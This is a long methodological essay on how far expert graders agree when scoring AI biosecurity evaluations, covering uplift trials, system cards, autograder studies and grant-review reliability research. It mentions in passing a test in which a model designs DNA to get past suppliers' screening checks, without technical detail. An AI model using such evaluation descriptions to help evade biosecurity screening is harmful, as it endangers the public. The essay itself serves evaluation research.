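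Developers earn the points for reporting grader agreement, however low it is, so a reported alpha of 0.20 would get the full point and an unreported alpha of 0.90 would get nothing. Developers can withhold hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, confirms that it has seen them. That exception makes sense for a rubric about a pathogen, but not for an agreement statistic such as kappa, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

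The agreement criterion is rather easy to satisfy. A developer gets half a point for stating that agreement was high, a claim no reader can check. Reporting a Spearman correlation can earn a full point, though it compares only how graders rank the answers and so ignores differences in leniency. The criterion also doesn't require a confidence interval.

STREAM includes sample passages that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to show what good reporting looks like. One contains the words "Krippendorff's alpha = 0.81", but they invented this figure, so it is not evidence that biologists agree about dangerous protocols. They also invented the five graders with doctorates in microbiology, the eight minutes that each grader spent on a question and the 23% of questions on which scores differed. A correlation of about 0.8 between an autograder and three experts, in another sample passage, is also invented.

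The sample also leaves unclear whether the alpha covers the 7% of responses that the fictional graders excluded because they couldn't reach a consensus after discussing their differences. A real report should include this, because leaving out the most disputed answers would normally make agreement look better than it was.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but they expect many of its requirements to matter for uplift studies and red-teaming too. Because the standard wasn't written for those studies, its three criteria are better used as questions to ask about them than as grounds for marking them down.

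### What the public accounts disclose

Six sets of human grades show how much evaluators publish about grader agreement. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study with GPT-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a trial of written plans and a set of 33 questions. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers a trial of virology protocols. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses expert scores from two biology tests, BioTAQ and TwistDNA, to judge autograders at the research organisation RAND.

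| Evaluation | Graders in total | Graders per answer | Blind? | Independent? | Agreement statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 uplift study, OpenAI | Two experts, plus an autograder | One scorer and one checker | Yes | No, the second expert confirmed the first one's scores | None in the main text |
| Plans with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | Not stated (Deloitte did the grading) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
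| 33 questions, Anthropic | Not stated (external experts) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None, but "low scoring reliability" |
| Protocols with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| BioTAQ, Dev and colleagues | Three | Three | One model wrote every answer | Not stated | None between experts |
| TwistDNA, Dev and colleagues | Three | One | Not stated | Only one grader per answer | None possible |

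Where agreement is listed as "not stated", the developer may have calculated it and left it out, or shared it only with a government. But a reader judging the published result can't give the developer credit for figures that aren't there.

### One scorer and one checker

OpenAI published its study in January 2024, so its GPT-4 results are out of date. The grading arrangement still deserves a close look because readers can easily mistake it for double grading.

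Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students each attempted five written tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. This produced about 500 answers, which one virologist from Gryphon Scientific scored from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Gryphon's biosecurity specialists also wrote the tasks and rubrics. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an autograder checked them again. The human graders didn't know whether a participant had used GPT-4. The main text doesn't give the number of scores these checks changed.

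Agreement can appear higher when a second expert checks the first expert's scores instead of scoring the answers independently. A checker who sees a 6 only has to decide whether 6 is defensible, and a 5 or a 7 would often be just as defensible. Suppose two experts, scoring ten answers independently, would give the same score on two, differ by one point on seven and differ by three points on one. Exact agreement would be 20%. If the second expert instead saw the first expert's scores and objected only to gaps of two points or more, nine of the ten scores would stand and agreement would appear to be 90%.

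Seeing the first score can also influence the checker, who may look for reasons to keep it. Psychologists call this anchoring. A check like this can still catch slips, such as a step the first grader overlooked. It is much less likely to reveal that the first grader is a point stricter than most virologists, because each score would look reasonable by itself.

Relying on one grader matters less for the comparison between people with and without GPT-4, because the same person scored everyone without knowing who had it. A strict grader would have lowered both groups' scores by about the same amount. Inconsistent scoring wouldn't cancel out in this way, which is a concern with only 25 people in each group. The average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among biologists and 0.25 points higher among students, though neither difference was statistically significant.

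OpenAI also compared how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it used as a threshold for increased concern. This count is more sensitive to differences between graders. A check that accepts one-point differences can't rule out that another virologist would have scored every answer one point higher, which would have turned every 7 into an 8.

Blinding may also have been imperfect. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant detail, so a grader could sometimes have guessed who had used it. If two graders both made that guess and let it influence their scores, they would agree because of the guess rather than the quality of the answer.

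OpenAI suggested that its different rubric might partly explain why its conclusions differed from those of RAND's 2024 red-team study, which found that language models did not increase access to information. That's plausible, but without agreement figures it is hard to separate the effect of a rubric from the effect of the graders.

OpenAI has also used autograders in place of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite its system card for o3 and o4-mini as an example. The company checked the autograder in its gpt-oss model card against a single trusted expert. That check measures agreement between a model and a person, so it can't provide the figure for agreement between experts that is missing from the table.

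### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's 2025 system cards describe tasks and thresholds in some detail but give little information about graders. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans using a detailed rubric. People with basic internet resources averaged 25% of the marks, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the second average by the first, which gave 2.53. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk at an acceptable level and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

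Grader leniency affects the ratio between two averages more than the difference between them. If a stricter team had deducted four percentage points from every plan, the gap between the groups would still be 38 points. But the averages would fall to 21% and 59%, and the uplift ratio would rise to 2.81, just above the acceptable level.

The result for Claude Opus 4.5 was even closer to a threshold. In this trial, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with the model averaged 0.668, an uplift of 1.97 times over the internet-only group, which must therefore have averaged about 0.34. Anthropic had registered in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal. Deducting slightly more than 0.01 from every score would have raised the uplift above 2.

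This arithmetic assumes that a stricter grader deducts the same amount from everyone. If a grader took 10% off every score instead, the ratio wouldn't change. Differences between participants may well have caused more uncertainty than the graders did, since Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 percentage points for both averages in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic also calls its thresholds for the Opus 4.5 trial highly conservative, so there is no reason to think it made the wrong decision about either model. But when a result falls within 0.03 of a threshold, readers need to know how strict the graders were. Anthropic doesn't identify the graders for the Opus 4.5 trial and states only that Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric.

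Comparing critical failure counts between trials assumes that graders were equally ready to call an error critical in each one. The average count fell from 9.57 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 8.36 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5. Anthropic calculated uplift separately for each trial, using that trial's own internet-only group, partly because participants in the newest trial had four days instead of two. The failure counts have no such adjustment.

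Deloitte also revised its rubric for the earlier trial of weapon plans. Under the new rubric, the uplift from Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53. Rescoring old results makes models easier to compare, and it would also have been a good time for a second team to grade the same plans independently.

Anthropic was more candid about its set of 33 questions on biological weapons, warning that the test had "low scoring reliability due to human grading". External experts graded the answers by hand, with a separate rubric for each question, and Anthropic compared the results with answers it had collected from people in summer 2024. Opus 4 did better than human experts on 17 questions, short of the threshold of 27.

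This is the only statement about reliability in the table, and it would probably earn half a point under STREAM. It doesn't identify the problem, which could be that different experts gave different scores, that individual experts were inconsistent, or that the model's graders were stricter than those who had graded the human answers. The conclusion looks fairly safe anyway, since the model would have needed to win ten more questions to reach the threshold. Anthropic's November 2025 card still lists these questions among its tests but has no results for them.

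Red-teaming provides even less evidence about grader agreement. For both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity to spend two days exploring whether the model could help experts devise new weapons. With Opus 4.5, the specialist judged some of the model's ideas credible, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Anthropic treated this as a preliminary warning sign and planned more tests. That seems right, since nobody knows whether a second specialist would have agreed. A separate exercise with Opus 4 involved several people from Deloitte, but Anthropic summarised their findings together, so readers can't tell whether they were unanimous.

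In April 2026, Anthropic again relied on expert red-teaming and uplift trials to test Claude Mythos Preview. A month later, it used only automated biology tests for Claude Opus 4.8, because it had concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, 2026). The decision about Opus 4.8 was therefore based partly on experts' judgements of Mythos Preview.

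Automated grading removed disagreement between graders but not error. In one of the automated tests, a model has to design DNA that would get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. Under the grading script, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview scored zero mainly because the script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. Rerunning the script on the same designs would presumably have produced the same scores, and so perfect agreement.

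By September, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The three chemistry experts who differed sharply over that model each rated a different scenario, so their agreement can't be calculated. Organisers could fix this with little extra work by asking each expert to read and rate the other two conversations as well. The resulting nine ratings would be too few for a precise figure, but they would help show whether the low score came from a strict expert or a poor session.

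Mowshowitz quotes a top feasibility score of 3 out of 10 for Fable and Mythos 5.2, but a maximum is very sensitive to the most lenient grader. The score is much more reassuring if several experts independently scored every report than if only one expert read each, because a report that got a 3 from one expert might have got a 5 from another.

### RAND's expert scores

BioTAQ comes closest to what STREAM asks for. It has 48 questions about engineering bacteria. Three biologists with doctorates, who had no training beforehand, scored each answer against a checklist of one to 22 items. Dev and colleagues averaged the three scores and treated the average as the correct score. Three scores for each answer are enough to calculate alpha, but neither the results nor the grading appendices include it.

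Averaging graders' scores hides their disagreement. On a ten-item checklist, scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same average as scores of 2, 5 and 8, but the second answer needs another look before anyone treats its average as correct. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that human graders make mistakes, and they suspect that incorrect expert scores and ambiguous questions may prevent their tests from measuring further improvements in autograders. A measure of agreement between the three biologists would have helped to show how close that limit was.

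The one published figure for agreement between people compares three research assistants, who had no more than introductory college biology, with three expert biologists who graded the same 48 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the assistants' scores were an average of 0.187 away from the biologists' average (95% confidence interval 0.156 to 0.222), or nearly two items on a ten-item checklist. It's hard to know how bad this is without the same figure for the biologists. The assistants did almost as well as a specialist if each biologist was typically 0.15 away from the other two, but far worse if the biologists were only 0.03 apart.

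Calculating the experts' figure would take some care, because each expert's own score makes up a third of the average. If everyone's errors were independent, equally large and normally distributed, an expert would appear about 29% closer to the average than an equally able outsider. Comparing each expert with the average of the other two removes this advantage, although the average of two scores is slightly noisier than that of three.

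The biologists also read the answers in a fixed order. If all three became stricter as they got tired, they would all give the later answers lower scores. This shared drift would look like a real difference between answers and inflate the agreement statistic. Giving each grader a different random order would avoid this.

Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced BioTAQ in an earlier RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They describe preliminary evidence that their autograder "reaches parity with human experts" and call for a more rigorous study of its accuracy. Parity means less when the experts often disagree, because an autograder that matches experts as often as they match one another has reached parity whether that rate is 95% or 55%.

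TwistDNA tests whether a model can complete a DNA order through a supplier's software. Seven models each made ten attempts, and three biologists scored the 70 records from 0 to 6. Only one biologist scored each record, so these scores can't be used to measure agreement.

Dev and colleagues also used HarmBench, a general test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Three people had marked each answer 0 or 1, and the researchers summed the marks into a scale from 0 to 3. They interpreted totals of 1 and 2 as partial compliance, which may be harder to judge. But these totals also mean that the graders disagreed. The answer might have been partly harmful, or clearly harmful but missed by one grader. Biosecurity organisers who add up yes/no verdicts on feasibility would face the same ambiguity, and should keep the individual verdicts.

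### Recoding the laboratory trial

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, illustrates how scoring can be reliable but not valid. It revisits the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, in which language models gave novices little or no advantage in laboratory work.

One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and then join them in the laboratory. Sixty people in the language-model group requested materials, and under the original coding, 56 of them had chosen correctly. Only 12 people went on to make the right product, so most appeared to have failed at the hands-on work.

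However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and recoded each person by the pieces they used in their last attempt.

| | Recoded as correct | Recoded as incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Originally correct | 33 | 23 |
| Originally incorrect | 0 | 4 |

The two codings match for 37 of 60 people (62%), a Cohen's kappa of only 0.16. The two groups of researchers followed different rules, so this figure doesn't measure inter-rater reliability. Two people applying the original rule might have agreed every time, since it only requires checking a request form for the right pieces.

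The change of rule raised the success rate for the hands-on step from 21% (12 of 56 suitable attempts) to 41% (12 of the 29 people who could have succeeded). The 29 exclude another four people who had the right pieces but used the wrong method to join them. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that bad advice from the models explains part of the poor result that others had attributed to a lack of practical skill. They also point out that nobody can know whether the people who chose the wrong pieces would have failed at the bench anyway.

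The equivalent mistake in a written test would be a rubric that gives credit for mentioning the right component even if the answer also recommends three wrong ones. The best protection is to take a sample of high-scoring answers and check what a reader would do with them.

### Figures from medicine and biomedical research

Researchers in nearby fields do publish agreement figures for expert graders. These figures show what can happen when experts grade long or difficult answers, but none comes from a biosecurity test, so they don't measure how far biosecurity experts agree.

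Philipp and colleagues set a useful example by reporting how many physicians took part in their benchmark of German clinical questions, how many read each answer and how closely the physicians agreed. A company could publish the same facts about a biosecurity test without revealing any question or answer.

The most worrying comparison is from Yao and colleagues' study of a lung-cancer research task. The two experts had an ICC of −0.15, which is best read as no evidence that they could reliably distinguish better analyses from worse ones. If this is the ICC for a single grader, the upper limit of a rough 95% confidence interval is only about 0.3, so their agreement probably wasn't good, even allowing for the small sample.

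The experts' scores also differed by an average of 0.67 points, while the effect under study was 0.39 points. Averaging over enough answers can reveal an effect smaller than the usual gap between two graders, provided that the same people score both groups. But with 21 analyses and an ICC below zero, a difference of 0.39 deserves little weight. Biosecurity uplift trials often have a similar number of answers, which is a good reason not to assume that graders agree just because they are experts.

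In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, a study of research on how microbes cause cancer, at least two of three experts chose the same answer on 310 of 336 multiple-choice items (92%). This is a weak test of agreement because three people fail it only if they all choose different answers. If they picked at random from three equally likely options, at least two would match 78% of the time. With four options, at least two would match 62.5% of the time.

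The test is even weaker when experts favor one option. If the experts ignored the question and chose three options at random 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, at least two of them would match on 92% of items, the same as the real result. The 92% also doesn't show how many of the 310 items had one expert who disagreed with the other two. The study's alpha of 0.34 counts those disagreements, so it better measures how far the experts agreed.

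## Where experts disagree: feasibility, novelty and severity

A single agreement figure for a whole test doesn't show what the graders disagreed about. To find out, organisers can calculate agreement separately for each scoring dimension, type of task and pair of graders, and then read the graders' written reasons. None of the biosecurity evaluations described above has published such a breakdown. Explanations of why biosecurity graders disagree must therefore rely on the scoring task itself and on related evidence, mostly reviews of research proposals and surveys of experts on biological risk.

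### Locating the disagreement

Suppose two virologists, A and B, and a security specialist, C, each score 20 plans from 0 to 10 on feasibility, novelty (how far a plan goes beyond known methods) and severity (how much harm it could enable). The table gives the average gap, in points, between each pair's scores on each dimension.

| Pair | Feasibility | Novelty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
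| A and C | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| B and C | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The three graders nearly agree about severity and all disagree about novelty. On feasibility, the two virologists agree with each other but not with C. Averaging all nine gaps gives 1.9 points, which obscures this pattern because it looks like moderate disagreement about everything. Splitting the feasibility scores by task would help explain why C differs. If C differs only on plans that involve buying materials, C is probably considering something the virologists ignore. If C also differs on pure bench protocols, C may not know enough virology to judge them.

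Adding scores across dimensions can hide disagreement completely. A grader who gives 8 for feasibility and 2 for novelty has the same total as one who gives 2 for feasibility and 8 for novelty. But with only 20 plans, breaking the scores down by dimension, task and pair of graders leaves four or five in each cell, so the breakdown is more useful for choosing which answers to reread than as a finding.

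Rereading matters because each grader's average score can miss most of the disagreement. Grant review is a useful comparison because scientists scoring research proposals also judge plans that nobody has carried out. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. On a scale from 1 to 7, a review was on average 0.57 points from the mean score for its proposal. Adjusting for each reviewer's general leniency or strictness reduced this difference by only about 0.009 points, or 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular proposals. Leniency could matter more in a small biosecurity panel new to the rubric, but it would be unwise to assume that it explains most of the disagreement.

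### What graders assume about feasibility

A written protocol never covers everything, so graders have to fill the gaps. They may disagree because they have different users in mind, even when they have all read the answer correctly. Suppose a protocol for harmless bacteria includes the instruction "purify the DNA" without further detail. One grader assumes that the user would buy a standard kit and follow the leaflet. Another imagines a user who has never heard of such kits, and marks the step as missing.

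The time available matters as much as the user's skill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, drew on a survey of 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Their median estimate of the chance that someone with a science degree would reconstruct a known virus was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Two graders who both accepted these estimates would differ almost ninefold if one pictured a user who gives up after three months and the other a user who persists for a year.

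Graders also have to decide whether an error would end the project or merely delay it. As a rough check on his estimates, Righetti calculated that a protocol with 14 hard steps, each with a 3% chance of a mistake, would succeed 65% of the time. That assumes any mistake ends the project. If the user could notice and correct two out of three mistakes, the success rate would be 87%. So graders who agree about how often each step goes wrong can still disagree about whether the whole protocol would work, and they can't resolve that disagreement with a rubric that scores only "feasibility".

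### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Assumptions about the user matter most where a task depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain in the lab and find hard to write down. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about how much it limits people. Some thought that even a biologist with a laboratory doctorate would struggle to reproduce a known pathogen outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

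Those who consider tacit knowledge a strong barrier point out that published experiments rarely work on the first attempt in a new laboratory. Researchers have to adapt them by trial and error, and much of what they learn is never written down. Some techniques also depend on manual skill. Righetti cites one account in which a scientist had to learn how hard to press when crushing cells, and another in which people needed weeks to learn to pipette properly. Several interviewees said that new students take months to carry out protocols, even with a supervisor.

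The sceptics reply that many of these accounts describe laboratories of the 1980s and 1990s. Kits have since simplified some of the difficult steps, and video tutorials now show techniques that people once had to learn in person. The sceptics also note that talent varies, so the average student's progress is a poor guide to what the quickest could do. By 2024, AI models were answering many questions that virologists had written to be obscure to outsiders, which suggests that some of this knowledge was less hidden than the virologists thought.

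In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak set out SecureBio's case against relying on this barrier. They argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty, and that treating them as one makes the barrier look higher than it is. They roughly estimate how long each kind takes to acquire.

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
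| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier to novices, but claim that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require it. They argue that the basic skills are well documented, that people can learn them in weeks, and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. As evidence that such skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who each year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms.

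The number of graduates is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence about someone working alone, because most graduates had teachers and a functioning laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closer to that situation, and its low completion rate supports the view that the barrier is strong, at least over two months. But Rodriguez and colleagues later found that many participants had used the wrong pieces of DNA, which is a planning mistake rather than a lack of manual skill.

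The main disagreement is over which row of the table the hardest unavoidable step belongs in. Jia and colleagues place the steps of the simplest route near the top, while their critics would place at least one near the bottom. Nobody can settle this in public for a real weapon, because doing so would require naming the steps.

Graders can use the table whichever side they take. A rubric can have them decide which skill each gap in the protocol calls for and whether the user described in the rubric would have that skill, instead of whether tacit knowledge would stop the user. If two graders then put the same step in different rows, someone could check that specific disagreement, for example by giving students a harmless equivalent to try.

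### When a virologist and a security specialist disagree

A complete plan has a laboratory part and an operational part, which includes getting materials and avoiding detection. Suppose a virologist gives a plan 9 out of 10 for feasibility and a security specialist gives it 3. Both could be right, because the experiment might well work but the user would probably be caught before starting it.

The average score of 6 suggests a fairly workable plan, which neither grader believes. If the scores mean 90% and 30% chances of success, and the two parts are independent, the whole plan has a 27% chance. But the parts are probably not independent. Several people who read a draft of Righetti's report pointed out that someone capable of difficult laboratory work is likely to be better than average at everything else. A security specialist should therefore estimate the chance of success for someone who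 has already completed the laboratory part, and the rubric has to make this clear.

When graders give the whole plan a single score, such as the one on RAND's nine-point scale, readers can't tell which part each grader was judging. Separate scores for each part would solve this, especially if the panel includes at least two people from each field. If the virologists agree with each other about the laboratory work and the security specialists agree with each other about the operation, the graders are reliable and the word "feasibility" was too broad.

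Graders sometimes disagree because they have seen different evidence. The survey that Righetti used asked experts how likely someone with a science degree would be to obtain one kind of sensitive genetic material. The median estimate was only 10%, even if the law didn't require suppliers to check orders. A large cluster of experts gave far higher figures, and some of them cited private tests of the suppliers' defences. A virologist who had never seen those tests could give a careful, well-argued score that was badly wrong. Showing graders the same evidence might help, if the organisers have permission to share it, but rewriting the rubric wouldn't.

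Replacing the security specialist with another virologist would not necessarily improve agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that disagreement was higher among reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge than among general panel members, by about 15% of the average. They had expected the specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more points on which informed people differ, or funders may have sent them the most complex proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise did not agree any better on which proposals deserved funding.

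### Novelty depends on what the grader has read

Novelty scores depend on what a grader already knows, because an idea looks new to someone who hasn't seen the paper that first proposed it. A citation can often settle that kind of disagreement. Disagreements about what should count as new are harder to settle. A model might combine two familiar methods, swap in a component that any specialist would have considered, or suggest something nobody has published because nobody expects it to work. One grader might give an untested idea full marks for originality, while another gives it nothing until there is some reason to believe it. Graders in OpenAI's 2024 study, which scored answers for innovation, would have faced the same choice.

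The best evidence on how far experts agree about new ideas comes from AI research. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 researchers reviewed proposals for experiments with language models. The proposals included 49 ideas from human experts, 49 from an AI system and 49 that a person had selected from the same system's output, with some overlap between the last two sets. Two to four reviewers scored each idea without knowing its source, and a language model had rewritten all the ideas in a uniform style to make the source harder to guess. In 298 reviews, they rated novelty, feasibility, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, using a form that defined each score.

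To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same measure gave 66.0% for papers submitted to one AI conference in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at another in 2024. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, the reviewers of ideas reached only 12%, compared with 32% and 44% for the reviewers of finished papers. Si and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that their reviewers had no experimental results to look at, which is also true of graders of biosecurity plans.

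Si and colleagues don't break this figure down by dimension, so it measures agreement about which ideas were better, not about novelty alone. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't new. Biosecurity panels could require a citation from any grader who gives a low novelty score and let the other graders see it in a later round. Novelty may also be no easier to agree on than general quality. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, a short paper on grant review by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, cites earlier research in which reviewers agreed no better about criteria such as originality than about overall merit, and sometimes agreed less.

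The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study agreed only weakly about individual ideas, but on average they gave the AI system's ideas higher novelty scores than the human experts' ideas (5.64 against 4.84). The difference remained when the researchers compared each reviewer's scores only with that reviewer's other scores. In a biosecurity evaluation, however, the single most dangerous idea often matters more than the average one, and weak agreement about individual ideas makes it hard to identify. The models in the study are long out of date, but there is no reason to think reviewers would score differently now.

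The order in which graders read answers can also affect their scores. The AI system produced 4,000 initial ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. A grader who had already read several versions of an idea might well find the next one less novel than a grader who read that version first would.

Organisers should also be wary of asking for one overall score. In the same study, overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so the reviewers seem to have largely ignored feasibility when judging ideas overall. If biosecurity graders were asked for a single "concern" score, some might also ignore feasibility while others based their scores mostly on it.

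Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reported an even worse result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers score 25 real applications. From 83 ratings, they estimated reliability at zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). They concluded that the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

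Part of the problem was how the reviewers used the scale. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Two biosecurity graders could likewise list the same two flaws in a plan but score it 7 and 4. Their written reasons would show that they agreed about the plan and differed only in how they used the scale.

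### When all the scores are low

Pier and colleagues' result may well reflect how similar the applications were, rather than arbitrary expert review. The NIH had funded all 25, which put them in roughly the top 18%. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that a reliability of zero is quite likely in a group this similar, even if reviewers can easily tell good proposals from bad ones. They tested this on all 72 proposals submitted to one biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the best fifth or so of the proposals, estimates of zero became plausible.

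Biosecurity plans often have the same problem at the other end of the scale, because nearly all are poor. Erosheva and colleagues found that reliability estimates of zero were less common among the worst proposals than among the best, but still plausible. They recommend against calculating reliability for such a narrow group, and suggest that anyone who does should at least call the figure "local".

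Hesselberg and colleagues' data show how misleading a comparison between a narrow and a wide set of scores can be.

| Funder | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Average distance from the proposal's mean | ICC for one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Reviewers at the Foundation Dam were only about half as far apart as those at the Kavli Trust, yet their ICC was lower because their scores covered a much narrower range. (The Kavli Trust had only twelve reviewers, so its figures may not be typical.)

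Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers of European research proposals, both before and after the reviewers met to discuss them. The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. Reported agreement can therefore be either very high or very low when proposals are similar, which is another reason to publish the gap in points.

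A pass mark can hide disagreement about poor proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, reviewers scored proposals from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the researchers treated anything better than 2.0 as worth funding. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was worth funding for 81–82% of the poorer proposals but only 33–35% of the best ones, even though their scores were further apart for the poorer proposals. For example, reviewers who give 2.5 and 4.5 agree that a proposal fails but differ widely on its quality.

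In a biosecurity test with a pass mark of 5 out of 10, graders who give an answer 0 and 3 agree that it fails, but they may have different reasons. The grader who gave 0 may object to the second step, and the other to the seventh. This difference hardly matters for the model they are testing. But if the next model corrects the second step, the first grader's score could rise above 5 while the other's stays at 3, and the panel would appear to have lost its ability to agree. Organisers can anticipate this if they record the graders' reasons.

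### What graders assume about severity

Severity is harder to check than feasibility or novelty. To judge how much harm an answer could enable, a grader has to imagine an attacker, how a disease would spread and how well doctors and governments would respond. It is also unclear whether the score should assume that the plan works. One grader might give a hopeless plan for a terrible disease a 9 because it would be catastrophic if it succeeded, while another might give it a 1 because it would almost certainly fail. A third might mark it down because the same information is already in textbooks.

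SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts for testing whether models refuse dangerous requests. Fifteen experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote the prompts, then approved them by consensus over three rounds. They decided that models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144, which they classed as harmless.

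SecureBio's post doesn't report how often the experts chose the same group before reaching a consensus. That figure would be useful because a final consensus shows only that the experts could all accept a label, and some may have given way. A count of the prompts that changed group between rounds would help too. The experts labelled questions rather than answers, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they could agree on the severity of a long answer, which might be vague or alarmingly specific.

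The three groups also combine an estimate of harm with a view about who should have access. Two experts could expect the same harm from a piece of information and still disagree about whether it belongs in the middle group, because one trusts the checks on researchers and the other doesn't. Most of the harmless prompts that cautious models refused were close to the boundary with dangerous topics. The experts may have found those prompts difficult too, though the models' mistakes don't prove it.

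Surveys of experts on biological risk show how far assumptions about harm can differ. They are only indirect evidence about graders, because respondents make forecasts rather than score written answers. One question in the larger survey that Righetti used was whether a design for a pathogen that could cause an epidemic is already known. The answers formed two clusters, one high and one low, so an average would have fallen between them, at a figure that few respondents believed.

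Some of this split came from the wording. Several people who gave a probability above 95% cited the viruses behind past pandemics, though these wouldn't necessarily cause a new one today. Many also seemed unsure whether to take public health measures into account, though they were meant to. Righetti gave the survey little weight on this point. But the people he interviewed separately were also divided about whether known candidates would spread, so better wording probably wouldn't have removed the whole split.

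Righetti also asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his risk model in early 2025. They gave a low and a high estimate for each part, and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's reasons. In several cases one person's entire range lay above another's, but the group medians were close to each other and to Righetti's figures. For the current yearly chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group, the median expert estimate was 0.2% and Righetti's was 0.15%.

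Similar medians are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which may have pulled their estimates towards his. A median can also hide disagreement, just as an average can, so a developer should report the spread of severity scores as well as the median.

The reviewers' uncertainty also grew as the questions required more assumptions. Their typical range covered about a factor of ten for the number of people capable of making a known virus, a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and a factor of a thousand for expected deaths. A severity score resembles the estimate of expected deaths. Graders would probably agree more if they scored the attacker, the spread of the disease and the response to it separately, and the separate scores would at least show which assumption they disagreed on.

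### Telling a vague rubric from real uncertainty

Some of these disagreements would disappear if the rubric were clearer, while others reflect things that nobody knows.

| Dimension | A clearer rubric could settle | Only evidence could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | How skilled the user is and how long they have | Whether that user could learn the hardest step in that time |
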